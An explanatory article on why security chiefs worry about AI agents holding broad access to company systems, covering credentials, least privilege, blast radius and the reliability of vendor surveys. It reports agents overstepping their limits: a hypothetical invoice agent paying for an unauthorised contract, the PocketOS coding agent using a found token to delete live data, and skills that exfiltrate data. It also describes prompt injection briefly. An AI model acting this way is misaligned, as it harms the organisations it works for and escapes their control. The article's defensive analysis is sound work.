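# Why security chiefs fear AI agents with broad access to company systems

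## What an AI agent is and what access it is given

An AI agent is software in which a language model pursues a goal over several steps, choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. The tools are ordinary computer functions, such as searching a mailbox, looking up a customer, running a command or sending a payment. For example, a program that reads a complaint, finds the order, works out the refund and sends the reply is an agent, unlike a chatbot that only drafts the reply. Companies now connect agents to their email, files, source code, payments and production systems (the live systems that customers depend on). The chief information security officer, or CISO, is largely responsible for deciding how much access each connection allows.

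A CISO runs an organisation's defences against theft, tampering and disruption. The *Guidelines for cyber security roles* (2026), from the Australian Signals Directorate, the Australian government's cyber security agency, task the CISO with overseeing the security programme, keeping a register of the systems in use, managing risks from suppliers and directing the response to incidents. They also have the CISO report directly to the board, rather than through another executive who might have reasons to soften the news. For financial firms in New York, the title has a legal definition. The *2023 DFS Cybersecurity Regulation* (2023), from the state's financial regulator, NYDFS, makes the CISO responsible for implementing the firm's cybersecurity programme and enforcing its policy.

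Nearly all of the 650 CISOs in a 2026 survey by Splunk, which sells security software, said they are now responsible for AI governance and risk, Turner reported. That doesn't make them the owners of every agent. The consultancy Deloitte advises companies to settle in advance who may approve an agent's deployment, who may pause or restrict it, and which of its actions need a person's approval. The CISO helps set the security controls around those decisions "without becoming the default owner of the business outcome". For example, the head of customer support decides whether a refund agent is worth having, and the CISO handles the questions of whether it may hold a key that moves money and who can switch it off on a Sunday night.

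### The working loop

An agent works in a loop, which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes in its developer documentation. A person states a goal. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, sends the model that goal with standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model responds with text, a request to use a tool, or both. The harness runs any requested tool and sends back the result, and the model chooses its next action based on that result. When the model responds without requesting a tool, the loop ends and the person receives that response.

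In an example from Anthropic, a programmer asks an agent to fix the failing tests in a file. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures. It reads the file and the tests, edits the file, and runs the tests again. All three now pass, and the agent reports back. The programmer specified none of these steps, and a bigger job can involve dozens.

The model only requests actions, and the harness carries them out. A company can therefore put a rule between the two that blocks a tool or holds a request until a person approves it. If a request is refused, the model receives the refusal as another result and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Everything the agent reads, including a stranger's email, goes into the same running text as the user's instructions. That text has a maximum length. When a session nears it, Anthropic's harness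 replaces the older part with a summary, which may omit specific instructions from early in the session.

### How companies control access

Companies built their access controls for people and for programs that do one fixed job. Each person or program has an identity, the record that represents it across the company's systems. Logging in, or authentication, uses a credential such as a password, key or token to prove that a request comes from that identity. The next step is authorisation, in which the system checks the identity's permissions, meaning what it will technically let that identity do, and allows or refuses the request. Setting permissions person by person would take too long, so administrators group them into roles. Everyone in customer support, for example, gets the same set.

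Programs that run unattended log in through a service account, an identity that doesn't belong to any person. After a login, a system often issues a token, a string of characters that the program presents with each later request in place of the password. A token usually allows only certain kinds of action and expires after a while. Programs also use API keys to access one another, and these often last until someone cancels them. Each system keeps a log of which identity did what, and when.

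*Back to the Future*, a blog post by two security specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that a fixed API key does not prove identity, because any person or program that gets hold of it can use it. Even when a login reliably identifies the agent that sent a request, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) stress in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that this does not establish that anyone wanted the agent to make it.

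### One refund, four credentials

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. A support employee asks an AI agent to prepare a refund, which she will check and release herself.

She has already signed in through the company's single sign-on, one login that opens many applications. The model first requests a search of the support mailbox, and the harness passes the request to the mail service with an OAuth token. OAuth is a standard that lets a person authorize one program to act for her in another without giving it her password. She did this by clicking "allow" when she first connected the mailbox. The search returns the customer's message, which contains an order number, and the model requests the matching customer record. The company never linked its customer database to employees' logins, so the agent uses a different credential for this request,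 the key to a service account that every copy of the support agent shares.

The third system the agent uses is the payment system. Stripe's *Treasury for agents*, part of the payment company's documentation, describes two ways to give an agent access. OAuth is for an agent acting on behalf of a user's Stripe account, and an agent API key is for one that needs "independent, persistent access". This company chose the key because the agent also works overnight. The agent finds the charge, fills in the refund, drafts a reply to the customer and then stops. It reaches all three systems through connectors, which are links that let an agent use another application, often through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

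If nobody took trouble over the settings, the credentials compare with the task roughly like this:

| System | Credential | What the credential permits | What this refund needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company login | Employee's single sign-on | Everything her role allows | Starting the agent, releasing the refund |
| Mailbox | OAuth token | Reading all support mail, writing to anyone | Reading one message, drafting one reply |
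| Customer records | Service-account key | Reading and changing every record | Reading one record |
| Payments | Agent API key | Searching all charges, issuing any refund | Finding one charge, preparing one refund |

The last column shows the agent's task authority, which is what the organisation meant it to do in this task. This rarely matches its permissions, shown in the column before. SecureAuth's *Stripe*, a documentation page from a vendor of access controls, warns that an agent with a Stripe connection can search customers and charges but "can also issue refunds" and change other data in the account. A careful administrator could give the agent a restricted key, which Stripe's *API permissions reference* says allows only the requests whose permissions the company assigned to it. The key could then cover looking up charges but not issuing refunds. However, those permissions apply to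 kinds of request, so they don't limit the agent to a particular customer on a particular occasion. Surapani and colleagues make the same complaint about email, where a typical permission to send does not specify the task or the recipient.

### Least privilege and blast radius

Least privilege is the principle that an actor should hold only the permissions its current task needs. Applying it to conventional software is tedious but doable. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with phone apps. An app's developer knows the app's purpose and picks its permissions before anyone installs it, and a reviewer can check those permissions against the code. With an agent, the reviewer has only a request in plain language and no such code to check.

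In their example, a user asks an agent to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, saying that the job is done. The agent needs only to open one page and write in one comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. But by then it has read text on that page that an outsider may have written, so it is no longer safe to ask the model what access it needs. Wiping its memory first would make this safe, but the earlier work would be lost. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

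An agent's permissions will probably exceed what its task requires, so it helps to measure the damage the excess allows. Blast radius is the harm an agent could still do with all enforced controls in place. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for CISOs from a company that itself sells agents, defines it similarly. A ban on refunds above 100 dollars reduces the blast radius if the payment system enforces it, but not if it is only a line in the agent's instructions, which the model may fail to follow.

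An agent that can't refund more than 100 dollars at a time can still issue a thousand refunds of 99 dollars, so the company also needs to cap the daily total. Requiring an employee to approve each refund protects the money better, provided the payment system blocks the refund until then. But it doesn't protect customer records. OpenAI says that when an agent summarises customer cases and drafts replies, approval can hold back the outgoing message, but the agent has already read the sensitive data, which could still leave the company by another route.

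### What "access to everything" means

No company hands an agent literally everything. In practice the phrase covers two arrangements.

In one, the agent runs as the employee who started it. It works on her laptop under her account, or she gives it her passwords, a practice NIST describes as already common. Company systems then treat the agent's requests as hers, so it can open whatever she can, including folders from projects she left years ago and a payroll file that a colleague shared by mistake. Much of the company's protection came from her having no reason or time to look in those places. An agent searching for anything relevant to its goal may well look there, and the log will record its activity under her name.

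The other arrangement is to give the agent a service account with wide rights. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, describes a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and can write anywhere in the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both. The insider is not in the privileged IT group, but the agent's permissions allow the deletion. Because nothing checks who asked, anyone who can give the agent instructions can use its permissions.

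The agencies recommend never granting an agent broad or unrestricted access, and using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, that rules out the refund agent, which handles personal data and money. The advice is cautious, and current use already goes beyond it. The agencies note in the same guidance that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

### An employee, a program and an agent

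Employees have always held more access than they need, and service accounts have long had excessive rights. AI agents raise a new concern because of how they behave once they have access.

An agent resembles conventional software in speed. An employee who misreads the refund policy makes a few wrong payments before a colleague notices, whereas a program or an agent with the same error can make hundreds.

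An AI agent is closer to a person than to conventional software in how predictable it is, and in some ways it is less predictable than a person. Conventional software follows steps written by its developers, which a reviewer can test in advance. A model can respond differently to the same request because its output involves random sampling, as Christodorescu and colleagues note. Passing a test is therefore evidence of how an agent will behave later, but doesn't guarantee it.

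An agent differs most from an employee or conventional software when a case falls outside the rules. OpenAI's guide gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, which will stall the invoices. An employee would recognise that renewing means signing a new contract, and ask someone. Conventional software would stop, because its rules don't cover renewals. The agent may infer that renewing would help with the invoices and try to pay. If the supplier is approved and the amount is within the limit, the payment will pass every technical check, even though nobody has authorised the company to sign a contract.

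This comparison makes employees look a little better than they are, since people also bend rules and sign things they shouldn't. It is also a thought experiment, so it doesn't show how often real agents behave this way. But it does show a gap in the old controls. Companies could tolerate loose permissions partly because staff hesitate and ordinary software stops, but an agent may do neither.

### The five worries

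CISOs have five main worries about agents. An agent may have far more access than its task needs, so any error or theft can affect more systems and data than it should. It may go beyond its task even when nobody is attacking it, because a further action seemed to serve the goal. An outsider may plant text in an email, document or web page that the agent mistakes for an instruction, and so turn the agent's access against its owner. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The security team may be unable to see what an agent did, or to stop it in time. And when an agent causes damage, it may be unclear whether the employee who started it, the department that deployed it or the supplier that built it is responsible.

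## What security chiefs say worries them, and how far the surveys can be trusted

Most of the evidence on how many CISOs share these worries comes from surveys, and firms that sell or invest in security products pay for most of those. Their headline figures on agents range from 37% to 92%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what each firm asked and which answers it counted.

### Excess access and weak oversight

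Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* is the survey that deals most directly with agents' access. Okta sells identity management software, which handles logins and permissions. It worked with the research firm Apprize360 Intelligence to survey 306 CISOs, heads of cybersecurity and other senior security executives in six countries, and finalised the data in June 2026. Respondents who weren't CISOs had to confirm that they led their organisation's security policies or oversaw its incident response.

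Of these executives, 81% were concerned about excessive AI access. Elsewhere in its report, Okta describes the same 81% as "deeply concerned" that nobody properly reviews this access, which is hard to reconcile with its country figures. In the UK, 46% were "very concerned", and only the American share was higher. Even if every American had given that answer, the share across all six countries would be at most about 54%. So unless the scale had a stronger option, more than a quarter of all respondents gave a milder answer that Okta counted towards the 81%.

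Okta also asked respondents how far they agreed with three statements: "I know where my agents are", "I know what my agents can connect to" and "I know what my agents can do". It reports the answers as confidence, saying that 47% are confident they can identify all their agents, 46% that they can control what agents reach, and 45% that they can authorise what individual agents do. For each statement, fewer than 30% strongly agreed.

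These are probably the most useful numbers in the survey, but Okta reads more into them than the statements support. A CISO may know that the refund agent can reach the payment system and still have no way to stop it. At one point Okta describes the 45% as executives who can authorise individual tool calls "using context and intent clues", which is much harder than knowing what an agent can do.

Knowing where a company's AI agents are doesn't seem to make executives much less worried about them. Among those fully confident that they knew, roughly 80% were still highly concerned about excessive access and permissions, compared with 81% of the whole sample. Okta concludes that visibility "modestly tempers" the worry, but the two figures are practically the same. One explanation is that finding an agent doesn't reduce its permissions. It is also possible that four in five executives will express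 concern about almost any risk a survey names, whatever their own situation. Okta's data can't separate the two explanations. The first seems right about the mechanism, but the second probably accounts for some of the 80%.

The practices respondents reported partly justify the worry. One in four said they treat agents exactly like human identities, and 21% use shared credentials or service accounts with broad permissions. Another 20% let each team manage the agents it deploys, case by case.

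### CISOs in their own words

Named CISOs who discuss agents and don't work for a security vendor are hard to find, and those few often appear in a vendor's publication. Suhel Khan, CISO of the billing software company Chargebee, calls visibility "the biggest gap today" in *The 2025 State of Agentic AI Security Report*, published by Akto, which sells protection for agents. Khan argues that a company can't enforce guardrails if it doesn't know what its agents are doing, and that without observability "every control is guesswork". Poor visibility of AI identities was also the barrier to securing AI that Okta's respondents named most often, at 48%, ahead of budget and headcount at 39%.

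Mandy Andress, CISO of Elastic, a data analysis firm that also sells security software, has a different worry, about outsiders using AI against the company. Claims Journal (2025) quotes Andress as saying that attackers "moved first and have the edge" with convincing phishing emails and deepfakes. Giving the company's own agents less access would do little to stop these attacks, yet surveys often report both worries together as AI risk.

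Other speakers have a product to sell. Mike Beck, the CISO of the security company Darktrace, says AI systems "drift, adapt and sometimes behave in unexpected ways". The remark may well be true, but it comes from Darktrace's announcement of a product that watches for such behaviour. *AI agents need tighter access controls, say leaders* (Tarre, 2026) reports leaders' warnings about agents' broad authority in production systems. One of those leaders is Garret Gross, "Field CISO" at the vendor Portnox. A field CISO usually advises customers and prospects rather than running a company's defences.

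Some of the more candid remarks are anonymous. One executive told Okta that AI tools seem almost designed "to make you want to overshare". Expert Insights' *AI Was Supposed to Make CISOs' Lives Easier* describes the "YOLO developer", an engineer who gives agents "dangerous levels of permissions" without thinking about security.

Academic interview studies aren't run by companies selling a product, but the best recent ones cover only part of the subject. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) examines language models in security operations centres, the teams that watch for attacks and respond to them. CISOs and managers there questioned who controls the use of these models. Interviewees said that the tool works fine for a while, habits shift, and people eventually skip the review "because it's easier". Many of the practitioners also admitted that they don't understand what language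 models can do, which should lower trust in survey answers about confidence.

### Answers that nearly everyone gives

Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* shows how much a survey's headline depends on which answers the sponsor counts as concern. The company hired AimPoint Group to survey 1,540 security staff in 14 countries, online, in October and November 2025. One question began "How concerned are you about the security implications of" and listed several AI technologies, including agents. For agents, apparently 15% answered "extremely", 30% "very" and 32% "moderately".

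Counting only the two strongest answers gives 45%. Darktrace's *Over Three-Quarters of Security Professionals Concerned About AI Agent Risk* (2026), a press release, gives 76%, which fits a count that also includes "moderately" (the small difference is presumably rounding). Darktrace's summaries of the survey also give a third figure, 92%. That figure requires counting a further 16% of respondents as concerned, although Darktrace's own chart labels that group "Not". The label probably stands for a mild answer such as "slightly". All three figures come from the same people answering the same question, and the highest includes nearly everyone who had any concern at all.

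Darktrace's summary misleadingly compares the 44% who are "extremely or very concerned" about outside chatbots and similar models with the 92% who are "concerned" about agents, which makes agents seem twice as worrying to security staff. On the same scale, the figures are about 44% and 45%. Darktrace's breakdown by sector has a similar problem. It reports that between 66% and 87% of respondents in each of five sectors are "extremely or very concerned" about agents, which is hard to reconcile with an overall figure of 45%. The sector figures probably include people who are only moderately concerned.

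Cloud Security Alliance's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) repeats the highest figure, 92%, in its headline. The alliance, an industry body, credits the text to Darktrace, but a reader could easily mistake the number for the alliance's own finding. The body of the article gives the figure as 92% of "security leaders" rather than security professionals, but by Darktrace's own count, only 29% of respondents were chief information officers, CISOs or other security executives. Among executives, 47% were very or extremely concerned.

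Other vendors are just as careless with survey figures. NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security* says that "73% of CISOs fear AI agent risks", but its respondents also included chief data officers and other security executives. Palo Alto Networks' *Preventing AI Agents from Going Rogue* says that 63% of security leaders see employees unintentionally giving agents access to sensitive data as their biggest internal risk, but identifies the source only as "a recent survey".

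### How the question changes the ranking

Darktrace also asked for people's top concerns about AI use, and offered eight:

- exposure of sensitive data (61%)
- violations of data security and privacy rules (56%)
- misuse or abuse of AI tools (51%)
- software vulnerabilities in AI tools (49%)
- unauthorised access to AI tools, or unauthorised use of them (39%)
- tampering with the models themselves (34%)
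- weaknesses in AI components from suppliers (23%)
- shadow AI, meaning tools that employees use without approval (19%)

The shares add up to 332%, so respondents chose a little over three items each on average. Excess permissions and agents that go beyond their task were not among the eight options. A CISO worried about an agent with access to the payment system would have had to choose "exposure of sensitive data" or "misuse", and readers could not tell the reason for that choice from the ranking.

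Shadow AI comes last on Darktrace's list, but it was the top perceived risk for data exposure in a 2026 survey by the research firm ETR. These results needn't conflict. ETR was looking for causes of leaks, and shadow AI is one. Darktrace put causes and consequences on the same list, so people who had shadow AI in mind could have chosen "exposure of sensitive data".

Securing AI agents ranked as the most urgent concern in a mid-2025 survey of more than 110 security leaders by Team8, a venture fund that invests in cybersecurity. Team8's *AI, Risk, and the Road Ahead* (2025) puts it at 37%, just above employees' use of AI tools at 36%. Cybersecurity Dive repeats the 37%, but FIR Risk Advisory's *110 CISOs Told Us What Keeps Them Up at Night* (2025) gives 39% and calls the items "pain points", and Claims Journal reports that nearly 40% cited agents as an "unsolved" challenge. The change in wording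 matters more than the two-point difference, because a security chief can regard a problem as unsolved without finding it urgent.

In the same year, the consultancy BCG found that CISOs' top concern was instead AI-powered attacks, up 19 points from the year before. Okta's respondents also put attackers first when asked about threats, with 61% naming AI-powered phishing and 49% naming malicious AI agents. In Splunk's *The CISO Report 2026*, as Turner reported, 86% of CISOs feared that agentic AI would make social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or money) more sophisticated. *What 50 CISOs Told Us*, sponsored by Beyond Identity, which sells access controls, ranked data leakage first among AI risks, followed by shadow AI, ungoverned agents and over-privileged access.

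| Worry | Share | Question, as worded or described | Respondents | Date | Sponsor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Excessive AI access | 81% | Concern about AI access that nobody properly reviews | 306 CISOs and security executives | June 2026 | Okta |
| Not knowing where agents are | 47% say they know | "I know where my agents are" | The same 306 | June 2026 | Okta |
| AI-powered phishing | 61% | Most concerning AI threats | The same 306 | June 2026 | Okta |
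| AI agents in general | 45%, 76% or 92% | "How concerned are you about the security implications of" agents | 1,540 security staff | Oct–Nov 2025 | Darktrace |
| Exposure of sensitive data | 61% | Top concerns with AI use, several answers each | The same 1,540 | Oct–Nov 2025 | Darktrace |
| Securing AI agents | 37% | Most urgent concerns | Over 110 security leaders | Published July 2025 | Team8 |
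| More sophisticated social engineering | 86% | Fears about the effects of agentic AI | 650 CISOs | 2026 | Splunk |
| Data leakage | Ranked first | AI risks in 2026 budgets | 50 CISOs | For 2026 budgets | Beyond Identity |

The percentages in the second column aren't directly comparable, because Splunk and Team8 asked different kinds of question. Splunk's 86% agreed that phishing would get worse, which they could do without weighing it against other problems. Team8's 37% picked agents from among competing problems. That lower figure may well reflect stronger concern, so the column doesn't show that phishing troubles CISOs more than agents do.

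### Sampling error

Suppose a research firm had drawn its respondents at random from all the world's CISOs. The result would still vary by luck of the draw. The usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of people asked. If the firm repeated the survey many times with fresh random samples, about 95 in 100 of the results would fall within that distance of the true share. The margin is widest when p is one half. For 100 respondents, √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) is 0.05, so the margin is about 10 points in either direction. For Okta's 306 it is about 6 points, and for Darktrace's 1,540 about 2.5.

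Team8's survey has a margin of error of about 9 points, and its first and second concerns were one point apart, or roughly one person. Data leakage, which FIR Risk Advisory reports in third place with 33%, is also within that margin. So the survey supports the claim that agents were among this group's top concerns in 2025, but not that they were the top one. Okta's figures of 47%, 46% and 45% are also too close to rank. One point in that survey is three people, so the results don't show that CISOs find it easier to locate agents than to control them.

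The country figures are much less reliable. Americans made up 14.1% of Okta's sample, or about 43 people, which gives a margin of error of 15 percentage points for answers near 50%. Okta lists among its key findings that only 12% of American CISOs, or five people, feel fully aligned with their board and fellow executives on acceptable AI risk. Germany's 81% concern about AI phishing, which Okta calls the highest single-threat signal in the study, comes from about 21 of 26 respondents. In BCG's March 2026 survey of 302 CISOs, only 70 answered a question about which measures companies use to secure AI systems and agents, which gives a margin of error of about 12 points.

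Some differences are too large to be due to chance. In Okta's survey, 84% of Americans were extremely or very worried about AI-driven breaches, compared with 57% of all respondents. The survey included only 43 Americans, but the margin of error around their figure is about 11 points, smaller than the 27-point gap.

All these calculations assume random samples, but none of the three main survey reports describes its sample as random. If the respondents were unrepresentative, a larger sample, even one of 1,540 people, would make the estimates more precise without correcting the bias.

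### Who answers, and who pays

Nobody has a complete list of CISOs to sample from, so research firms usually recruit from panels, which are pools of professionals who have agreed to take surveys, often for a fee. Okta and Darktrace both used research firms, and neither publishes a response rate with its description of the method. Team8 named its survey after the CISO Village, its private community for security executives. Nearly 70% of the companies in that survey already had agents in production by mid-2025, so they were probably early adopters with more reason than most to think about agents.

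Differences in who chooses to respond could bias the results in either direction. A CISO who has just had a scare with an agent may be more willing to answer a survey about agents than one whose company has none, which would inflate the reported worry. But a CISO in the middle of a real incident has no time for surveys, which would have the opposite effect. The first effect is probably larger, but no published figure settles the question.

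Okta's results also depend on its mix of countries, so they describe its sample rather than CISOs worldwide. British and Japanese executives make up nearly 58% of the "global" sample. Taking Okta's figures at face value, about 53% of the non-Americans were extremely or very worried about AI-driven breaches. If half the sample had been American, and Americans and non-Americans had each answered at the same rates, the overall figure would have been about 68% instead of 57%.

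The surveys' sponsors have a commercial interest in the results. Okta writes that identity infrastructure is "both the problem and the solution" and, in its advice on shadow AI, recommends its own product, Okta for AI Agents. Darktrace published its survey on 3 February 2026, the same day it launched SECURE AI, a product that finds agents and monitors their behaviour, and it quoted the survey's figures in the launch announcement. A sponsor can get a useful result without falsifying anything, because it chooses the questions and answer options and can decide afterwards whether "moderately" counts as concerned.

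The way a survey defines its terms can also produce its findings. Okta reports that the more mature a company's governance of AI identities, the less it needs to worry about shadow AI and rogue agents. Respondents rated their own companies on a four-step scale, and the description of the top step included automated, real-time access controls and continuous monitoring of all human and AI identities. Executives who had just chosen that description were unlikely to say in the next answer that they couldn't find their agents. The relationship may be real, but this survey would have shown it even if it weren't.

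### What the surveys can still show

Comparisons within one survey are more reliable than its headline figure. If Darktrace's respondents were unusually anxious, they were presumably anxious about chatbots and agents alike, so comparing the two figures removes most of the bias. In late 2025, security staff were about as worried about agents as about outside chatbots. They were less worried about models their own company had built; about 34% were very or extremely concerned about those.

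Results that don't suit the sponsor also deserve more trust. Darktrace's new product looks for shadow AI, yet its survey respondents ranked shadow AI last of eight concerns. A company slanting the survey to help sell its product would have been unlikely to publish that result.

Survey questions about practice give better evidence than questions about confidence. An executive can check whether the company's agents share a service account, but has some reason to be embarrassed to admit it, so Okta's 21% may be too low. Confidence is much harder to interpret. German executives were the most confident of the six countries about overseeing their agents, yet 58% of them placed their companies on the two lowest steps of Okta's maturity scale. With about 26 German respondents, this could be chance. It could also mean that people who have barely started looking for agents don't yet know how many they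 have missed. If so, the true share of companies that know where their agents are is below 47%.

How CISOs spend their time is another kind of evidence, because meeting every week takes more effort than ticking "concerned" on a survey. Damore (2026), in *CISOs Build Practical Playbook for Governing Agentic AI*, reports that more than 30 CISOs met weekly earlier that year through the CyberRisk Collaborative, a peer group, to work out how companies can safely adopt agents that handle sensitive data and infrastructure. They wrote a toolkit on governing agents, setting security controls and monitoring what agents do. These CISOs were volunteers, so they are no more representative of the profession than Okta's sample.

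## How agents come to hold more access than their tasks need

Agents usually get excess access through ordinary shortcuts. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) has some of the most detailed figures on these shortcuts, from a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. In the survey, 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than their tasks need, though most of them agreed only "somewhat". Respondents' answers about their companies' practices are more informative.

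### Borrowed employee accounts

The quickest way to get an agent working is to let it log in as the person who uses it. In Baron's survey, 31% of organisations had agents operating under a human user's identity. Nobody has to decide what such an agent may do, because it inherits all the access the company gave the employee when it hired her and each time she changed teams. It also gains any access she gets later, such as to the payroll system.

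Only 18% of respondents said that an agent's access typically depends on permissions set for the agent itself. About half said that agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for a person or another system. Baron points out that inherited permissions apply automatically, but trimming them often takes a policy change or manual work, so an agent keeps the excess access unless someone removes it.

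### Shared service accounts

When several agents share a service account, the account must have every permission that any of them needs. Suppose the refund agent shares its account with an agent that answers questions about deliveries. The delivery agent only has to look up orders, but it can also issue refunds. If a third agent is added to the account and needs to change customer addresses, all three can change them. Removing a permission later is risky because the administrator may not know which agent depends on it.

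In Baron's survey, 43% of organisations used shared or generic accounts. Part of the reason is probably that reusing a working account is much faster than setting up a new one. Half of the respondents said that setting up and maintaining a typical agent's login arrangements takes at least a day, and 27% said four days or more.

### Long-lived tokens with wide rights

A token can allow too much and last too long. An engineer might create one with full rights for a weekend's data migration and leave it valid for years. Meanwhile, copies can end up in configuration files and on laptops, where an agent working on something else may find one. In the PocketOS case, a coding agent found a token this way and deleted a software company's live data.

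A third of Baron's respondents didn't know how often their organisation replaces its agents' credentials, and another 9% said rarely or never. In a survey commissioned by Strata, an identity software company, the Cloud Security Alliance found that 44% of respondents used or planned to use fixed API keys for agents. Strata's blog leaves out "or planned to" and so presents the whole 44% as current users.

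### Connectors approved as a whole

Administrators often approve a connector for one function and give the agent all its other functions too. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. If the user logs in with an older type of token that covers all her repositories (project folders), the agent gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes. It needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository.

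The agent has about 38 more tools than the task needs, and it can also use its tools in repositories the task doesn't involve. The user in the worked example has 50 repositories. If every tool worked in every repository, there would be about 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, and the task needs two. Even with the surplus tools switched off, the agent could still read the issues in the other 49 repositories.

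Other connectors also have more access than they need. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists email summarisers that can delete and send messages, and file tools that can open a user's entire home directory when they need only one project folder.

Agents can also overreach through skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 68,312 skills from public marketplaces and confirmed that 6,590, nearly 10%, took actions beyond what a task allowed or needed. One skill tracks periods of focused work on the user's computer. When asked for a graph of the past week, it also told the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account and to collect network settings and command history. Wu and colleagues generated the test tasks themselves, so the 10% measures how many skills can overstep,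 not how often they do so in daily use.

### Permissions that outlive their purpose

An agent stops with an "access denied" error the day before a launch. The engineer isn't sure which permission is missing, so she gives the agent an administrator role, which fixes the error. She means to narrow the role later, but unnecessary permissions don't produce errors, so nothing reminds her to do it.

The evidence for this route is thinner than for the others and mostly descriptive. *MCP-38* gives the example of "Permission Accumulation Over Time", in which developers request more permissions as they add features to a connector but keep those permissions after retiring the features. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reports that users often grant too much access when they face too many requests. Excess permissions were also common in automation before agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite an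 analysis of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, in which 99.8% had more permissions than they needed.

### Tools that staff connect without approval

In April 2026 the hosting company Vercel disclosed a breach that began with Context.ai's office suite, an AI tool Vercel had never bought. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026) gives both companies' accounts. At least one Vercel employee had apparently signed up for the suite with a work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions. Attackers broke into Context.ai, probably stole some of its users' OAuth tokens, and used one to get into Vercel's Google Workspace. From there they reached some internal systems and the credentials of a limited number of customers.

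The harm came from a standing permission that one employee had granted and an outsider then stole. Neither company blamed the AI tool for acting on its own. According to Context.ai, Vercel's settings seem to have let the employee grant such broad access, so Vercel could have restricted it but didn't.

Security leaders at large companies report that unapproved AI tools are common. Saviynt, which sells identity management software, surveyed 235 CISOs, chief information officers and other senior security leaders at American and British firms with at least 5,000 employees for its *2026 CISO AI Risk Report* (2026). Of these, 35% said they had found significant use of unapproved AI tools, and 40% had found limited use.

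### Access that nobody explicitly granted

Saviynt also writes that AI systems often have "privilege levels no one explicitly granted". The phrase appears in the report's introduction without a percentage, so it isn't a survey result, but it fairly describes borrowed accounts and shared credentials. An agent that uses them gets permissions that were granted to an employee or a service account, without anyone deciding that the agent should have them.

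In Saviynt's survey, 71% of respondents said AI tools can reach core systems such as Salesforce and SAP, and only 16% said this access is governed effectively. Saviynt's summary adds that 86% "don't enforce access policies" for AI, but the survey asked whether the organisation had formal policies for AI agents' identities and access. Some 14% had comprehensive, enforced policies, 36% had partial ones, 32% were still drafting them, 10% had none planned and 8% didn't know. So 42% said they had no policy in force, which is still many large companies but about half of Saviynt's headline figure.

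### Why roles suit employees better than agents

Computer scientists have wanted permissions to match individual tasks since at least 1975. Companies settled for setting permissions by role, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), because nobody could reset a person's permissions for every task. A support employee who handles forty complaints a day would need forty sets of permissions.

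The compromise was tolerable partly because employees don't use most of their access. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026*, produced with the data security company Cyera, examined usage records for 2.4 million workers who held 3.6 billion permissions, or about 1,500 each. Over 90 days, 96% of the permissions went unused. Much of that reflects people who never used an application at all. Among workers who used any permission, Oso puts the unused share at 83%, which is the fairer figure for someone who does the job. Some of the unused permissions may still be necessary, such as those an accountant uses only at the end of the year. Oso sells permission controls for agents, but its figures come from usage records, which makes them better evidence than most surveys.

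Granting permissions at installation requires the user to know beforehand which resources the program will need, as *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) points out. But an administrator doesn't know in advance what an employee will ask a general assistant to do, and so tends to allow everything the employee's role could plausibly require.

An agent is also more likely than an employee to use the access it has. An employee may have forgotten that she can still edit the price list from her previous job, but the harness gives the model a description of its tools, including those no one expected it to use. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 models in 544 scenarios, in which six of the models picked a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. The other five did so less often, so the tendency depends partly on the model.

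Checking an agent's permissions one at a time can miss some of the danger. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026), Parisel notes that an agent may be unable to read sensitive data but able to approve someone else's access to it. A reviewer looking for agents that can open the payroll file would overlook such an agent.

### Counting the surplus

*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) provides a dataset for measuring the gap between the permissions a role carries and those a task needs. Noyan invented a software company with six departments and had a language model write 600 requests that its employees might give an agent. In a separate step, a model labelled each request with the fewest permissions it needed, out of 15 types. The types include reading source code, running code, querying a database, sending email outside the company and reading Confluence,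 an internal wiki.

If an engineer asks the agent to summarise one Confluence page, the task needs only the permission to read Confluence. The Engineering role gives the agent 13 of the 15 permissions, so the task doesn't need 12 of the agent's 13 permissions, or 92%.

This is an extreme case, since most tasks need two to four permissions. Department roles allowed an average of about 11.5 permissions per request in Noyan's quality check, in which a reviewer relabelled 60 of the requests. That average is the check's 688 decisions, which covered only permissions the department's role allowed, divided by the 60 requests.

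| Task | Permissions held | Permissions needed | Surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarising one Confluence page | 13 | 1 | 12 |
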